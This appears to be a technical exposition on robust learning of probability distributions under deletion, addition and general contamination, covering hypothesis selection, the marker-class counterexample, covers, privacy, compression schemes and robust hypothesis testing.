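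With four outcomes, a learner could count how often each one occurs. Over infinitely many outcomes, no method that must choose from the list can guarantee a factor below 3. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019) proved in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* that this holds even for lists of two distributions, and that the factor falls to 2 if the method may output a distribution not on the list.

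In the example, the mixture of 45% candidate 1 and 55% candidate 2 is at distance 0.11 from candidate 1 and 0.09 from candidate 2, the same as the two gaps. Its distance from p is 0.21, less than twice 0.11. The mixture works because it is at least as close to each candidate as p is. For any distribution u with this property, and for the best candidate q*, the triangle inequality gives

d(p, u) ≤ d(p, q*) + d(q*, u) ≤ 2·d(p, q*).

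Some distribution always has the property, since p itself does, but the learner must find one without knowing p or its distances from the candidates. The main algorithm of Bousquet and colleagues keeps a lower bound on each of these distances, starting from 0. If some distribution lies within all the current bounds, give or take ε, the algorithm outputs it. Otherwise, by the minimax theorem of game theory, there are test functions, one per candidate, whose averages over the data show that at least one bound is too low. The algorithm raises that bound by ε/2 and tries again. No distance exceeds 1, so with k candidates the algorithm stops after at most 2k/ε rounds.

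In the transfer theorem, a selection method with a factor of 2 turns the distance (α+1)η between p and q* into a final error of (2α+2)η + ε. This is below the published (2α+4)η + ε, so the theorem holds as stated wherever such a method is available. By the same reasoning as before, the coefficient of η is also 2α+2 when error is measured against the clean distribution.

| Argument | Constant | Error bound for α = 3, η = 0.02 |
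|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 2α+4 | 0.20 |
| Printed proof with its sums corrected | 3α+7 | 0.32 |
| Minimum distance estimate, compared directly with p | 3α+3 | 0.24 |
| Selection that may leave the list | 2α+2 | 0.16 |

The conditions for the last row are mild. A robust learner may output any distribution, including one that isn't on the list. The list must be finite, and it is. Bousquet and colleagues work with finite sets of outcomes or with points in d-dimensional space, and they assume that the minimax theorem holds in the setting considered. On infinite domains, their sample sizes grow in proportion to the number of candidates or to its square root. With 2^n₁ candidates, the sample size is impractically large, but it is finite and doesn't depend on p, which is all that learnability requires.

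Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar (2026), in *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection*, later achieved the factor 2 on countable domains with O(log(k/δ)/ε²) samples, the same order as for the minimum distance estimate. Their algorithm requires the answer to be at least as close to each candidate as p is, and it gives each of these constraints a weight. In each round it forms a provisional answer by taking a weighted quantile of the candidates' probabilities at each outcome, then shifts weight towards the constraints that this answer violates. The output is a weighted average of the provisional answers, rescaled to total 1. For long lists, the output can't always be a mixture of the candidates, because earlier work, as Kale and colleagues report, showed that no fixed factor below 3 is possible for mixtures on lists of every length.

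Both factors, 3 and 2, are the best possible for arbitrary lists. The constants 3α+3 and 2α+2 in the transfer theorem might still be improvable, because the candidates there come from one learner run on overlapping subsets of one sample, and such lists might be easier than arbitrary ones.

### The same procedure with an ordinary learner

If the adversary can only add data, nothing is missing from the clean distribution q, so we can take the shared part m to be q itself. One subset of the candidate sample then consists of independent draws from q. On this subset, a learner built for clean data gets as close to q as the sample size allows, so a deletion-robust learner is unnecessary.

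The rest follows from setting α = 0 in the first step of the error table. The candidate q* is then practically equal to q, and its distance from p is at most η. The chosen candidate q̂ is within 2η of q*, so it is within 2η + ε of the clean distribution and within 3η + ε of the observed one. Ben-David and colleagues give the same constants, 2 and 3, in their theorem that every class learnable from clean data is additively robustly learnable. The factors improve to 1 and 2 if the selection step may choose a distribution that is not on the list.

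The Gaussian example with the added value 10 is an instance of this case. The method guarantees an error of at most 0.2 + ε from the clean distribution. It did better in the example only because the list happened to contain the exact answer and the other candidates were far away.

Tolerating additions therefore requires only a larger sample and adds an error proportional to η. The conference version proved the theorem for η below one quarter, and the revision removed that restriction. The change matters little, because a bound of 2η is already trivial when η is one half.

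An ordinary learner is not enough under general contamination, because the part shared by the true and contaminated distributions usually lies outside the class. For some classes, no learner can compensate for the deletions, because they remove the outcomes that distinguish members of the class. The transfer theorem must therefore assume that the learner is robust to deletion. Running such a learner on subsets of the sample and selecting among its outputs then handles the additions.

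### How large the samples and the list become

For accuracy ε = 0.1 and failure probability δ = 0.05, Ben-David and colleagues require a candidate sample of at least

n₁ = 162·(1 + ln(5/δ))/ε² = 16,200 × 5.605 ≈ 91,000

points, whatever the class. If the deletion-robust learner is demanding, n₁ is larger still, as it must also be at least four times the number of points that the learner needs. A sample of 91,000 points has 2^91,000 subsets, a number with more than 27,000 digits. A computer that ran the learner on a billion billion subsets per second would need a number of years that also has more than 27,000 digits. The selection sample, by the formula in the proof for additive contamination, is 162·(2n₁ + ln(5/δ))/ε², or about 2.9 billion points. That is a lot of data, but some companies have that much. The number of subsets is what makes the procedure impossible to run.

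Part of this size is unnecessary. The proof uses 91,000 points to ensure that the fraction of the candidate sample drawn from m is close to 1−η. But the procedure tries subsets of every size, so the sample only has to contain as many points from m as the learner needs. If the learner needs 100 points and η is below one third, a candidate sample of 200 contains at least 100 points from m with probability above 0.99999. The same formula then gives a selection sample of about 6.6 million. But 200 points still have 2^200 subsets, or about 10^60.

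Knowing η helps somewhat. The conference version of the proof assumes that η is known and runs the learner only on subsets that leave out a fraction η + 2ε/9 of the candidate sample. With η = 0.1, this reduces the list from 2^91,000 candidates to about 2^48,600.

Faster selection doesn't make the procedure practical either. *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, 2026) gives an algorithm with factor 3 that runs in time O(k·log(k/δ)/ε²) for k candidates. This is close to the best possible, since a method that ignores part of the list may miss the only good candidate. The algorithm is practical for a few thousand candidates, but the list here is too long even to write down.

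The theorem therefore shows only that data with both deletions and additions contain enough information to learn the class if data with deletions alone do. Ben-David and colleagues leave computing time aside and suggest that efficient algorithms may be too much to expect at this level of generality. Efficient methods for particular problems, such as the variance check for estimating a mean, use the structure of the problem instead of searching through all subsets.

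### When the contamination level is unknown

The transfer theorem assumes a deletion-robust learner that works without being told η, and the procedure doesn't use η either. In practice a learner often comes with a guarantee for one level only, such as 5% deletions. The theorem has a version for this case. A learner for deletions at one known level η yields a learner for general contamination at that level, by the same proof and with the same constants. (The published 2α+4 needs the same correction here.)

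If there is a separate learner for each level and the true level is unknown, the grid of guesses described earlier removes the need to know it, at the price of a factor of 3. Used together with the transfer theorem, this can become expensive. Let α = 3, and use the minimum distance estimate throughout:

- Removing the need to know η first raises the constant from 3 to 9, and the transfer then raises it to 3 × (9 + 1) = 30.
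- Transferring first gives 3 × (3 + 1) = 12 at each level, and removing the need to know η then gives 36.
- Running the learner for every guess on every subset, and selecting once from the combined list, gives 12.

The combined list works because it contains the output of the right learner on the right subset, and this output is within (α+1)η of p, apart from a small term for the grid spacing. Each use of selection multiplies the error by 3, so it is better to select only once. A few hundred guesses make the list a few hundred times longer, which barely changes its logarithm or the size of the selection sample.

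In general, we cannot avoid guessing η by measuring it from the data. Aamand and colleagues note in *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (2025) that even a rough estimate of the distance from p to the nearest candidate takes a number of samples that grows polynomially with the number of possible outcomes. Hypothesis selection finds a good candidate without revealing how good it is. Similarly, the transfer theorem guarantees an error of at most 3(α+1)η + ε, but η may remain unknown.

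Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, handle an unknown level without a selection sample. Their method uses only the answers that an algorithm gives for different assumed levels, together with the error that it guarantees at each level. It therefore also works for tasks other than learning a distribution, such as estimating a mean. Suppose an algorithm returns these four answers:

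| Assumed level | Guaranteed error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 4% | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 4.7 |

Each guarantee holds only if the true level is no higher than the assumed one. If two guarantees hold, their answers differ by at most the sum of the two errors. The answers for 1% and 2% differ by 0.8, which is more than the sum of their errors, 0.3, so the guarantee for 1% must be false. The answer for 2% is compatible with both answers for higher levels. The rule is to take the answer for the lowest level whose answer is compatible with those for all higher levels. Here that level is 2%, and its answer is 5.1. The error of the chosen answer is at most three times what the algorithm would guarantee if it were given the true level.

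A second rule improves the factor to 2. It takes the interval of values within the guaranteed error of each answer. The intervals for 2%, 4% and 8% overlap from 4.9 to 5.3, and the interval for 1%, from 5.8 to 6.0, lies outside this range. Any point in the overlap is off by at most twice the guaranteed error for the true level. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the answers and their guaranteed errors can achieve a factor below 2. For distributions, the overlap can be hard to compute, whereas the rule with factor 3 only needs the distances between pairs of answers.

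They also space their guesses geometrically, each one a fixed ratio below the last. With a ratio of 1.1, α = 3 and a final accuracy of 0.1, about 40 guesses are enough, while an evenly spaced grid needs about 240. The error grows by up to 10%, because the nearest guess may be 10% too high.

The method fails when a second quantity is unknown. For estimating a mean, good algorithms reach an error of order σ√η if they are given either the standard deviation σ or the contamination level η. Jain and colleagues show that no algorithm can do so without at least one of them. Suppose 90% of the observed values are 0 and 10% are 21, and the permitted error is Cσ√η + 1 for some constant C. If the data are clean, then η = 0 and the mean is 2.1. If every clean value was 0 and an adversary replaced a tenth of them, then σ = 0 and the mean is 0. The permitted error is 1 in both cases, and the observed data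 are the same, but no number is within 1 of both means.

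## How to check that a class can be learned after deletions

The transfer theorem requires a deletion-robust learner, and a class that can be learned from clean data may not have one. Ben-David and colleagues constructed a class that is easy to learn from clean data but that no learner can handle once an adversary has deleted a tiny fraction of the probability mass.

### The marker class

The outcomes in this class are pairs of whole numbers, and each distribution has three parts. Every distribution puts most of its mass on the pair (0, 0). It spreads a small amount evenly over a finite set unknown to the learner. It puts a still smaller amount on a single outcome, the marker, which is unique to that distribution and identifies its finite set.

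To define the class, number the non-empty finite sets of whole numbers A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and choose an increasing function g that grows faster than linearly, such as g(j) = j². For all i and j from 1 upwards, the class contains a distribution q(i, j) with

- mass 1 − 1/j on (0, 0),
- mass 1/j − 1/g(j) spread evenly over the pairs (a, 2j+1) with a in Aᵢ,
- mass 1/g(j) on the marker (i, 2j+2).

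For g(j) = j² and j = 25, the masses are as follows.

| Part | Clean data | After deleting the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Common point | 0.96 | 0.9615 |
| Hidden set | 0.0384 | 0.0385 |
| Marker | 0.0016 | 0 |

With clean data, the learner only has to look for a marker. If the sample contains one, the learner reads off i and j and outputs q(i, j) exactly. Otherwise it answers "always (0, 0)", which is at distance 1/j from the truth. This default answer is off by more than ε only if j is below 1/ε, and then the marker has mass at least 1/g(1/ε). The probability that n samples all miss it is at most

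(1 − 1/g(1/ε))ⁿ ≤ exp(−n/g(1/ε)),

which is at most δ once n ≥ log(1/δ)·g(1/ε). (The published proof prints the two cases the wrong way round.) For g(j) = j², ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 30,000 samples. That is the same order, 1/ε², as estimating the bias of a coin, and a slower-growing g such as j^1.1 needs even fewer. Fast learning from clean data is therefore no sign of robustness to deletions.

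Suppose the adversary now deletes the marker of a member with j = 25, which moves the distribution by only η = 0.0016. With unlimited data, the learner would lose almost nothing. But without the marker, it has to find the hidden set from the samples themselves, and that set can be larger than any sample.

Suppose the learner has n samples and the hidden set has mass w. We group the numbers from 1 to 4n into 2n pairs and form the hidden set by picking one number from each pair at random. The sample touches at most n pairs, so for at least n pairs the learner has no information about which number is in the set. In each of these pairs, one number has probability w/(2n) and the other has probability 0, so whatever the learner assigns to them, its two absolute errors add up to at least w/(2n) on average. Summing over n pairs and halving gives an expected total variation error of at least w/4.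 This bound still holds if we count any error above w as w. The error must then be at least w/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its average would be below (6/7)(w/8) + (1/7)w = w/4. Ben-David and colleagues take this bound from Lechner and Ben-David's *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (2023), which also inspired the class.

In the example, w = 1/26, so every learner has an error of at least 1/208, or about 0.0048, with probability at least 1/7 on some member of the class, however large the sample. A 1-robust learner with ε = 0.0016 would need an error of at most 0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.0032, which is below this bound. The error can also be much larger than 0.0048. If the hidden set is a tiny random part of a huge range of numbers, the learner can place almost no mass on the unseen part of the set, and the error approaches w, which is about 0.0385, or 24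 times the deleted mass.

The same class rules out every other constant α. With g(j) = j² and ε = 1/j², the forced error exceeds the permitted (α+1)/j² when j = 8α + 9. For α = 3, j is 33 and the adversary deletes less than 0.1% of the mass. g must grow faster than linearly because the adversary deletes 1/g(j) to cause an error of up to about 1/j. If g(j) were 10j, the answer "always (0, 0)" would be within 10η of the clean distribution whenever the marker was gone, and the class would be robust.

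Telling the learner η does not help, since the argument still works if the learner knows j and therefore η. Ben-David and colleagues also use g(j) = 32αj² to obtain, for each α, a class that fails at every level up to 1/(16α), even when the learner knows the level. For α = 3, this means every level above 0 up to about 2%.

Additions harm the marker class less than deletions do. An adversary can add false markers, which mislead the simple learner, but cannot remove the true marker, so running that learner on every subset of the sample still works.

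### Finite covers

A cover of a class at scale ε is a list of distributions such that every member of the class is within ε of at least one distribution on the list. If a class has a finite cover at every scale, it is robustly learnable under general contamination, and the transfer theorem is not needed to show this.

To see why, suppose we run hypothesis selection on a finite cover at scale ε/6. Some distribution in the cover is within ε/6 of the clean one, and so within η + ε/6 of the observed one. The minimum distance estimate has a factor of 3, and we allow ε/2 for sampling error, so the estimate is within 3(η + ε/6) + ε/2 = 3η + ε of the observed distribution. The constant is 2 when the error is measured from the clean distribution, as with additions alone.

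The Gaussians with variance 1 and a mean between 0 and 10 have a cover of 200 members at scale 0.01. Two of these Gaussians whose means differ by a are at most 0.4a apart in total variation distance, so the cover can use the means 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 9.975. Much larger covers can also work, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the cover's size. For ten independent yes-or-no outcomes, the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of the differences between their ten probabilities. Allowing 500 values for each probability gives a cover at scale 0.01 with about 10^27 members, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 62.

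The marker class has no such cover. It has infinitely many members with j = 25 whose hidden sets do not overlap, and any two of these members are 0.04 apart. No distribution is less than 0.02 from two of them, so no finite list can cover them all at a scale below 0.02.

Some robustly learnable classes also lack finite covers. Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues (2026), in *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable*, mention the class of point masses, in which each distribution always produces one fixed number. One sample is enough to learn the class, but any two members are at distance 1. Deleting part of a point mass and rescaling gives back the same point mass, so the class is robust to deletions with no error, and by the transfer theorem it is also robust to general contamination.

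Gaussians on the line with an unrestricted mean have no finite cover either, because those with means 0, 100, 200 and so on hardly overlap. The minimum distance estimate still works for this infinite list of candidates. One sample is enough to estimate the probabilities of infinitely many Yatracos sets at once if the sets have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points from which the sets can pick out every possible subset. For two Gaussians on the line, the Yatracos set is the region where a quadratic function is not negative, so it is an interval or the outside of one. No such set picks out the first and third of four points in a row without the others, so the VC dimension is at most 3. A similar argument gives a bound of 66 in ten dimensions. Gaussians are therefore robustly learnable with constant 3, whatever their means and variances.

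### Pure differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a randomized algorithm. Let x and x′ be datasets of the same size that differ in one entry. The algorithm M is (κ, λ)-differentially private if, for all such datasets and every set B of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ B] ≤ e^κ · P[M(x′) ∈ B] + λ.

Privacy is pure if λ = 0 and approximate if λ > 0. (The literature usually writes ε and δ for κ and λ.)

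Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class learnable under pure differential privacy is 3-robustly learnable under general contamination. The proof shows that privacy forces the class to have finite covers:

1. Take a private learner with κ = 1 that gets within ε/12 of any member of the class with probability at least 0.9, using n samples.
2. Suppose the class contains M₀ members that are all more than ε/6 apart. Being within ε/12 of one of them rules out being within ε/12 of another.
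3. Fix any dataset of size n. Changing its entries one at a time turns it into any other dataset of that size in at most n steps, and each step changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e. On the fixed dataset, the learner must therefore land within ε/12 of each of the M₀ members with probability at least 0.9e^(−n).
4. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so M₀ is at most (10/9)eⁿ.
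5. Since M₀ is bounded, we can keep adding members that are more than ε/6 from all earlier ones until no more fit. Every member of the class is then within ε/6 of one on the list, which makes the list a cover.

With n = 100, the list has at most about 3 × 10^43 members, and the natural logarithm of this bound is only about 100. Hypothesis selection on the list then gives the constant 3.

Conversely, a class with finite covers is learnable under pure differential privacy, because hypothesis selection can be done privately. A class therefore passes one check if and only if it passes the other, so one can use whichever is easier. Private selection also yields a learner that is both private and 3-robust.

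The proof depends on λ being zero. If λ is positive, its contributions add up over the n changes, and the bound in step 3 becomes trivial unless λ is below roughly e^(−n), so an approximately private learner can learn a class with infinitely many members that are far apart.

### Robust compression schemes

A sample compression scheme consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder knows the distribution and sees a sample from it. It sends the decoder a few of the sample points and perhaps some extra bits. The decoder, which doesn't know the distribution, must use this message to reconstruct it to within ε, with probability at least 2/3. The sizes of the sample and message may depend on the class and on ε, but not on the distribution.

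*Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (Boushehrian and Najafi, 2025) illustrates this with one-dimensional Gaussians. A sample of roughly (1/ε)·log(1/ε) points probably contains two points, x and y, that lie very close to μ − σ and μ + σ. The encoder sends these two points, and the decoder outputs the Gaussian with mean (x+y)/2 and standard deviation (y−x)/2.

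A real learner has no encoder, but it can try every possible message and use hypothesis selection to choose among the results. With 1,000 samples, there are a million ordered pairs of points to try, far fewer than the 2^1,000 subsets in the procedure for the transfer theorem.

The decoder in a robust compression scheme must come within αη + ε of the distribution that produced the samples, even when that distribution is contaminated. Selection then gives an error of at most 3αη, plus a term that shrinks with ε, so the class is robustly learnable. The converse also holds if the message can be any size, because the encoder can send the whole sample and the decoder can run the robust learner on it. Compression is still a useful way to check robust learnability, since a short message is often easier to find than a learner.

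The two-point scheme is not robust. For ε = 0.01, less than 1% of a Gaussian's mass lies within 0.01σ of μ − σ or μ + σ, and an adversary can delete all of it. The scheme becomes robust if the encoder can send any two clean points that are within 2σ of the mean and at least 0.1σ apart. It also sends a few extra bits encoding σ and the mean's position relative to the points, both in units of the distance between them. If at least half the clean mass survives, any reasonably large sample contains such a pair. About 95% of the mass lies within 2σ of the mean, so at least 45% remains there after the deletions. An interval of length 0.1σ holds at most 4%, so the remaining points cannot all be that close together. The decoder's accuracy is limited only by the rounding of the extra bits and does not depend on η.

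This extends to mixtures of k Gaussians. For each component, the encoder sends two points and some bits, which include the component's rounded weight. It leaves out components that have negligible weight or have lost at least half their mass. The adversary removed only η in total, so the components that lost at least half their mass have a combined weight of at most 2η. The decoder's answer is then within 2η + ε of the clean mixture and within 3η + ε of the observed distribution. Selection therefore gives a distribution whose distance from the clean mixture is at most 2η + 2 × 3η = 8η, plus a small term. In several dimensions the encoder needs more points per component. Boushehrian and Najafi report that Hassan Ashtiani and co-workers used compression to show that about kd²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn mixtures of k Gaussians in d dimensions.

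When a component of a mixture is deleted, the learner loses roughly that component's weight, because the other components remain recognisable. In the marker class, by contrast, deleting a mass of 0.0016 makes another 0.0384 unlearnable.

### Two checks that every learnable class passes

An ordinary compression scheme only has to work on clean data, so having one doesn't show that a class can be learned after deletions. Every learnable class has such a scheme, since the encoder can send all the samples that the learner needs. Even a very short message isn't evidence of robustness. The marker class has a scheme that uses a single point and no extra bits, in which the encoder sends the marker if the sample contains it and (0, 0) otherwise. But the class isn't robustly learnable, so it can't have a robust scheme.

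Approximate differential privacy does not help either. Ben-David and colleagues learn the marker class privately with a stability-based histogram, which estimates how often each value occurs and adds noise so that one person's data is never enough to reveal a value. To find every marker with mass at least 0.0016, their learner estimates frequencies to within 0.0004 and accepts a marker if its estimate is at least 0.0008. In a large enough sample, a marker of that mass very probably has a frequency above 0.0012, so the learner accepts it. A marker that never occurs gets an estimate of at most 0.0004, so the learner rejects it.

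Afzali and colleagues have since proved that every learnable class is learnable under approximate differential privacy, which settled a conjecture Ashtiani made in 2022. Two of them first obtained the result for countable domains by prompting the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The method splits the data into blocks and runs the ordinary learner on each. The resulting distributions are close but not identical, so a vote among them would have no clear winner. The algorithm therefore draws a synthetic dataset from each distribution, using the same random numbers for all. In the simplest version, it scatters random points over a rectangle and gives each distribution the first point that falls under its density curve. Two distributions at distance d then get different points with probability at most 2d. Most blocks get the same synthetic dataset, so the algorithm can release that dataset through a private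 vote and run the ordinary learner on it.

For a class that needs about 1/ε² samples without privacy, this general method needs about 1/ε⁴. Afzali and colleagues also show that a robust learner with constant C can be made approximately private with constant 8C² + 9C. For C = 3 the new constant is 99, so the guarantee is empty once η exceeds about 1%. Robustness therefore implies approximate privacy, but a check for robustness would need approximate privacy to imply robustness.

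| Class | Finite cover, or pure privacy | Ordinary compression, or approximate privacy | Robustly learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians with variance 1 and mean between 0 and 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| All Gaussians on the line | no | yes | yes |
| Point masses | no | yes | yes |
| Marker class | no | yes | no |

### Why there is no counterpart to the VC dimension

In yes-or-no classification, a class of classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and it is then also learnable agnostically. Researchers had conjectured that the VC dimension of the Yatracos sets plays the same role for classes of distributions. A finite value is enough for robust learning, as with the Gaussians, but Lechner and Ben-David proved that some learnable classes have Yatracos sets of infinite VC dimension.

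The result covers every test that consists of a list of conditions, where a class is unlearnable exactly when it meets all of them. Whenever a class meets one of the conditions, a finite set of its members must be enough to prove it. The VC dimension gives such a test, with the conditions "the VC dimension is at least 1", "the VC dimension is at least 2" and so on.

Suppose there were such a test for distributions. For each k, let Hₖ contain all distributions with mass 1 − 1/k on a common point and the rest spread evenly over some finite set. The pairing argument used for the marker class shows that no Hₖ is learnable. Each Hₖ therefore meets condition k, and finitely many of its members are enough to show this. Combining these finite sets gives a single class that meets every condition, so it is unlearnable according to the test. But for any ε > 0, all members taken from Hₖ with k ≥ 1/ε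 are within ε of the point mass at the common point, and only finitely many other members remain. The combined class therefore has a finite cover at every scale, so it is learnable and the test is wrong.

Finite covers also give robustness, so the pooled class is robustly learnable too. By the same argument, no test of this form exists for robustness to deletions or to general contamination.

The published version, Lechner and Ben-David (2024), left open whether a quantity that depends on the accuracy ε, as the size of a cover does, could characterize learnability. Lechner and Ben-David (2026), in *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning*, showed that distribution learning has no such dimension either. Establishing robustness to deletions requires using conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, or finding a robust learner or compression scheme for the class.

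### The objection that the class is contrived

The marker class refutes the general rule that learnable classes are robustly learnable, even though nobody would model real data with it. Lechner and colleagues, who use it against adversaries who see the sample, call the problem "somewhat contrived". Any proof that a class is robust to deletions must use a property that the marker class lacks. A small sample size and a short compressed message don't qualify, because the marker class has both.

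The failure also requires infinitely many possible outcomes, which real data never have. On a finite domain, the counterexample instead gives a very large difference in sample size. If the hidden sets contain only numbers up to one billion, the class has a finite cover at every scale and is robustly learnable. But the pairing argument still applies to samples of up to 250 million points. Once the marker is deleted from a member with j = 25, no learner can use a sample of that size to guarantee an error below 0.0048 with failure probability below 1/7. With the marker present, about 1,200 points are enough to identify the distribution with the same failure probability.

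In practice, one warning sign is that the learner needs a few rare records, such as calibration readings, to interpret a larger group of records. Losing the rare records is serious only if the larger group could follow so many different patterns that the learner cannot identify the right one from that group's data alone.

The counterexample does not affect the positive results for natural classes. Gaussians and their mixtures are robustly learnable, and current work on such classes mostly aims to reduce the error and the resources needed. For example, *Agnostic Product Mixed State Tomography via Robust Statistics* (2025) gives a near-optimal robust learner for product distributions, whose coordinates are independent. An earlier algorithm had an error of about √η, up to logarithmic factors, which is 0.1 at η = 0.01. One obstacle was that the standard bound on the total variation distance uses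 the Hellinger distance, which can be as large as √η when the total variation distance is only η. The new analysis replaces the Hellinger distance with a measure that follows the total variation distance closely.

Boushehrian and Najafi look for general conditions under which a class with an ordinary compression scheme stays learnable from altered samples. One condition, local Lipschitz decodability, requires roughly that the decoded distribution changes only a little when the points in the message move a little. The marker class is very far from meeting this condition, since neighbouring markers can stand for unrelated sets.

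Their adversary, however, is weaker than one who deletes samples. It can shift at most s of the n samples, and each coordinate by at most a fixed amount. The number of samples they require grows with s², so the altered fraction must shrink as the sample grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, in one dimension with ε = 0.1 and s = 100, the s² term alone requires a million samples, of which the adversary may alter 0.01%. The error then falls to ε without any term in η, but the result does not cover an adversary who deletes a constant fraction of the data.

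## What the same contamination level costs under each model

In distribution learning, a learner robust to deletions yields one robust to general contamination at the same level η, but with a larger error. A test between two known distributions has to meet a fixed error, so it must instead tolerate a lower level of contamination or use a larger sample. For this task, Vallinayagam and colleagues worked out almost exactly how levels of deletion, addition and general contamination correspond to one another.

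### Clipped likelihood ratios

Let q₁ and q₂ be the two known distributions. A tester receives samples from a contaminated version of one of them and must decide which one. The required sample size is the smallest number of samples at which the worst-case probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at most 1/10.

With clean data, the best test adds up log r(x) over the sample, where r(x) = q₁(x)/q₂(x) is the likelihood ratio, and decides for q₁ if the total is positive. If an outcome is possible under q₁ but impossible under q₂, its ratio is infinite, so an adversary can make the test choose q₁ by inserting that outcome once. The robust version therefore clips the ratios, replacing any ratio above an upper limit c with c and any ratio below a lower limit with that limit.

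Peter Huber showed in 1965 how to set these limits for additive and general contamination. Among all contaminated versions of q₁ and q₂, one pair, called the least favourable distributions, is the hardest to tell apart. The likelihood ratio test for this pair makes no more errors on any other contaminated versions than on this pair, so it is the best robust test. The pair's likelihood ratio at each outcome is the clipped value of r(x). Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that such a pair also exists for deletion and gave formulas for it.

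To find c, consider the outcomes whose ratio exceeds it, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be their total probabilities under q₁ and q₂. The adversary pushes the ratio of the two totals down to c:

- By deletion, the adversary removes η from Q₁, so Q₁ − η = cQ₂.
- By addition, the adversary puts η of new mass on these outcomes under q₂, and all clean mass shrinks by the factor 1−η, so (1−η)Q₁ = c((1−η)Q₂ + η).
- By general contamination, the adversary can remove η from Q₁ and also add η to Q₂, so Q₁ − η = c(Q₂ + η).

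Solving for Q₁ − cQ₂ gives η for deletion, cη/(1−η) for addition and (1+c)η for general contamination. When c is close to 1 and η is small, the value for general contamination is about twice each of the other two, so general contamination at level η has about the same effect as deletion or addition at level 2η.

The required sample size is 1/H² up to a constant factor, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the least favourable distributions p₁ and p₂. H² is the sum of (√p₁(x) − √p₂(x))² over all outcomes x.

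### Three outcomes, one of them rare

Vallinayagam and colleagues use a family of examples with three outcomes. One member of it is

q₁ = (0.49999, 0.500008, 0.000002) and q₂ = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

The third outcome occurs twice in a million samples under q₁ and never under q₂, so with clean data a tester can tell q₁ from q₂ by waiting for it. The first two outcomes also differ slightly in probability, but detecting that takes far more data. The table gives 1/H² in millions of samples.

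| Level η, per million | Deletion | Addition | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15,600 |
| 1.8 | 5.0 | 188 | 24,400 |
| 2.0 | 15,600 | 15,600 | 27,800 |

At a level of one per million, general contamination makes the third outcome useless for telling q₁ from q₂. The adversary deletes one of the outcome's two occurrences per million if the truth is q₁ and adds one per million if the truth is q₂, so the outcome occurs once per million either way. An adversary who can only delete has to remove both occurrences per million, and one who can only add has to add two, so each needs twice the level to do the same damage.

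At the same level, general contamination can require thousands of times as many samples as deletion or addition. This gap is bounded when η is at most a quarter of the total variation distance d between q₁ and q₂, because the required sample size then lies between 1/d and 1/d² under all three models, up to constant factors. Contamination below H²/9, with H² computed for the clean distributions, changes the sample size by at most a constant factor.

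### The exchange rates

Write n_del(η), n_add(η) and n_gen(η) for the required sample sizes. For any fixed δ₀ > 0, Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors,

- n_gen(η) is at most n_add(2η),
- n_gen(η) is at most n_del((2+δ₀)η),
- n_add(η) lies between n_del(η) and n_del((1+δ₀)η).

The constants may depend on δ₀ but not on q₁ and q₂. The results assume finitely many outcomes and a contamination level of at most d/4. The first comparison requires 2η to be at most d/4.

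The factor of 2 for addition cannot be lowered. In the example, general contamination at 1.0 per million requires 15,600 million samples, whereas addition at 1.8 times that level requires 188 million. Within the family, the ratio of these two sample sizes grows without limit as the third outcome becomes rarer.

For deletion, even a factor of exactly 2 is too small. General contamination at 0.9 per million requires 99 million samples, while deletion at twice that level, 1.8 per million, requires only 5 million. This gap can become arbitrarily large, so the slack δ₀ is necessary, though it can be as small as one likes.

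To withstand 5% general contamination, a test needs at most a constant multiple of the sample size that suffices against slightly more than 10% deletion, say 10.5%. Vallinayagam and colleagues measure deletion relative to the mass that remains, so 10.5% becomes 0.117 on their scale. Their theorem applies the factor 2+δ₀ on this scale, where 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 would mean deleting only 9.1% of the original mass, but in that form it holds only for small levels. Their proof matches general contamination at level η with deletion of a fraction (1+c)η of the original mass, where c can be close to 1. At η = 0.05, this fraction is slightly more than 10%.

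These comparisons concern sample sizes, but the test itself also has to change when the adversary can add data as well as delete it. In the example, the best test against deletion at 1.8 per million treats a single occurrence of the third outcome as proof of q₁. An adversary who can add data can cause a false detection of q₁ by planting one such outcome, so the tester has to lower the clip to the value for general contamination. An adversary who can only delete data cannot imitate this attack even at a higher contamination level, because deletion cannot produce an outcome that the clean distribution never produces.

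### Why a factor of 2 in the level matters

In the example, collecting a few times more data can't make up for a factor of 2 in the contamination level. Raising the level of general contamination from 0.9 to 1.0 per million multiplies the required sample size by almost 160, and raising the level of deletion from 1.8 to 2.0 per million multiplies it by about 3,000. When the third outcome is rarer, even smaller relative changes in the level have such effects. Vallinayagam and colleagues conclude that no general procedure can increase a test's robustness by a constant factor using only a constant factor more data. A sample size that suffices against 5% deletion therefore may not suffice against 5% general contamination, which can be as damaging as 10% deletion.

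If the contamination level rises by a small multiple of η², the sample size grows by at most a constant factor. Larger increases can make it grow by more.

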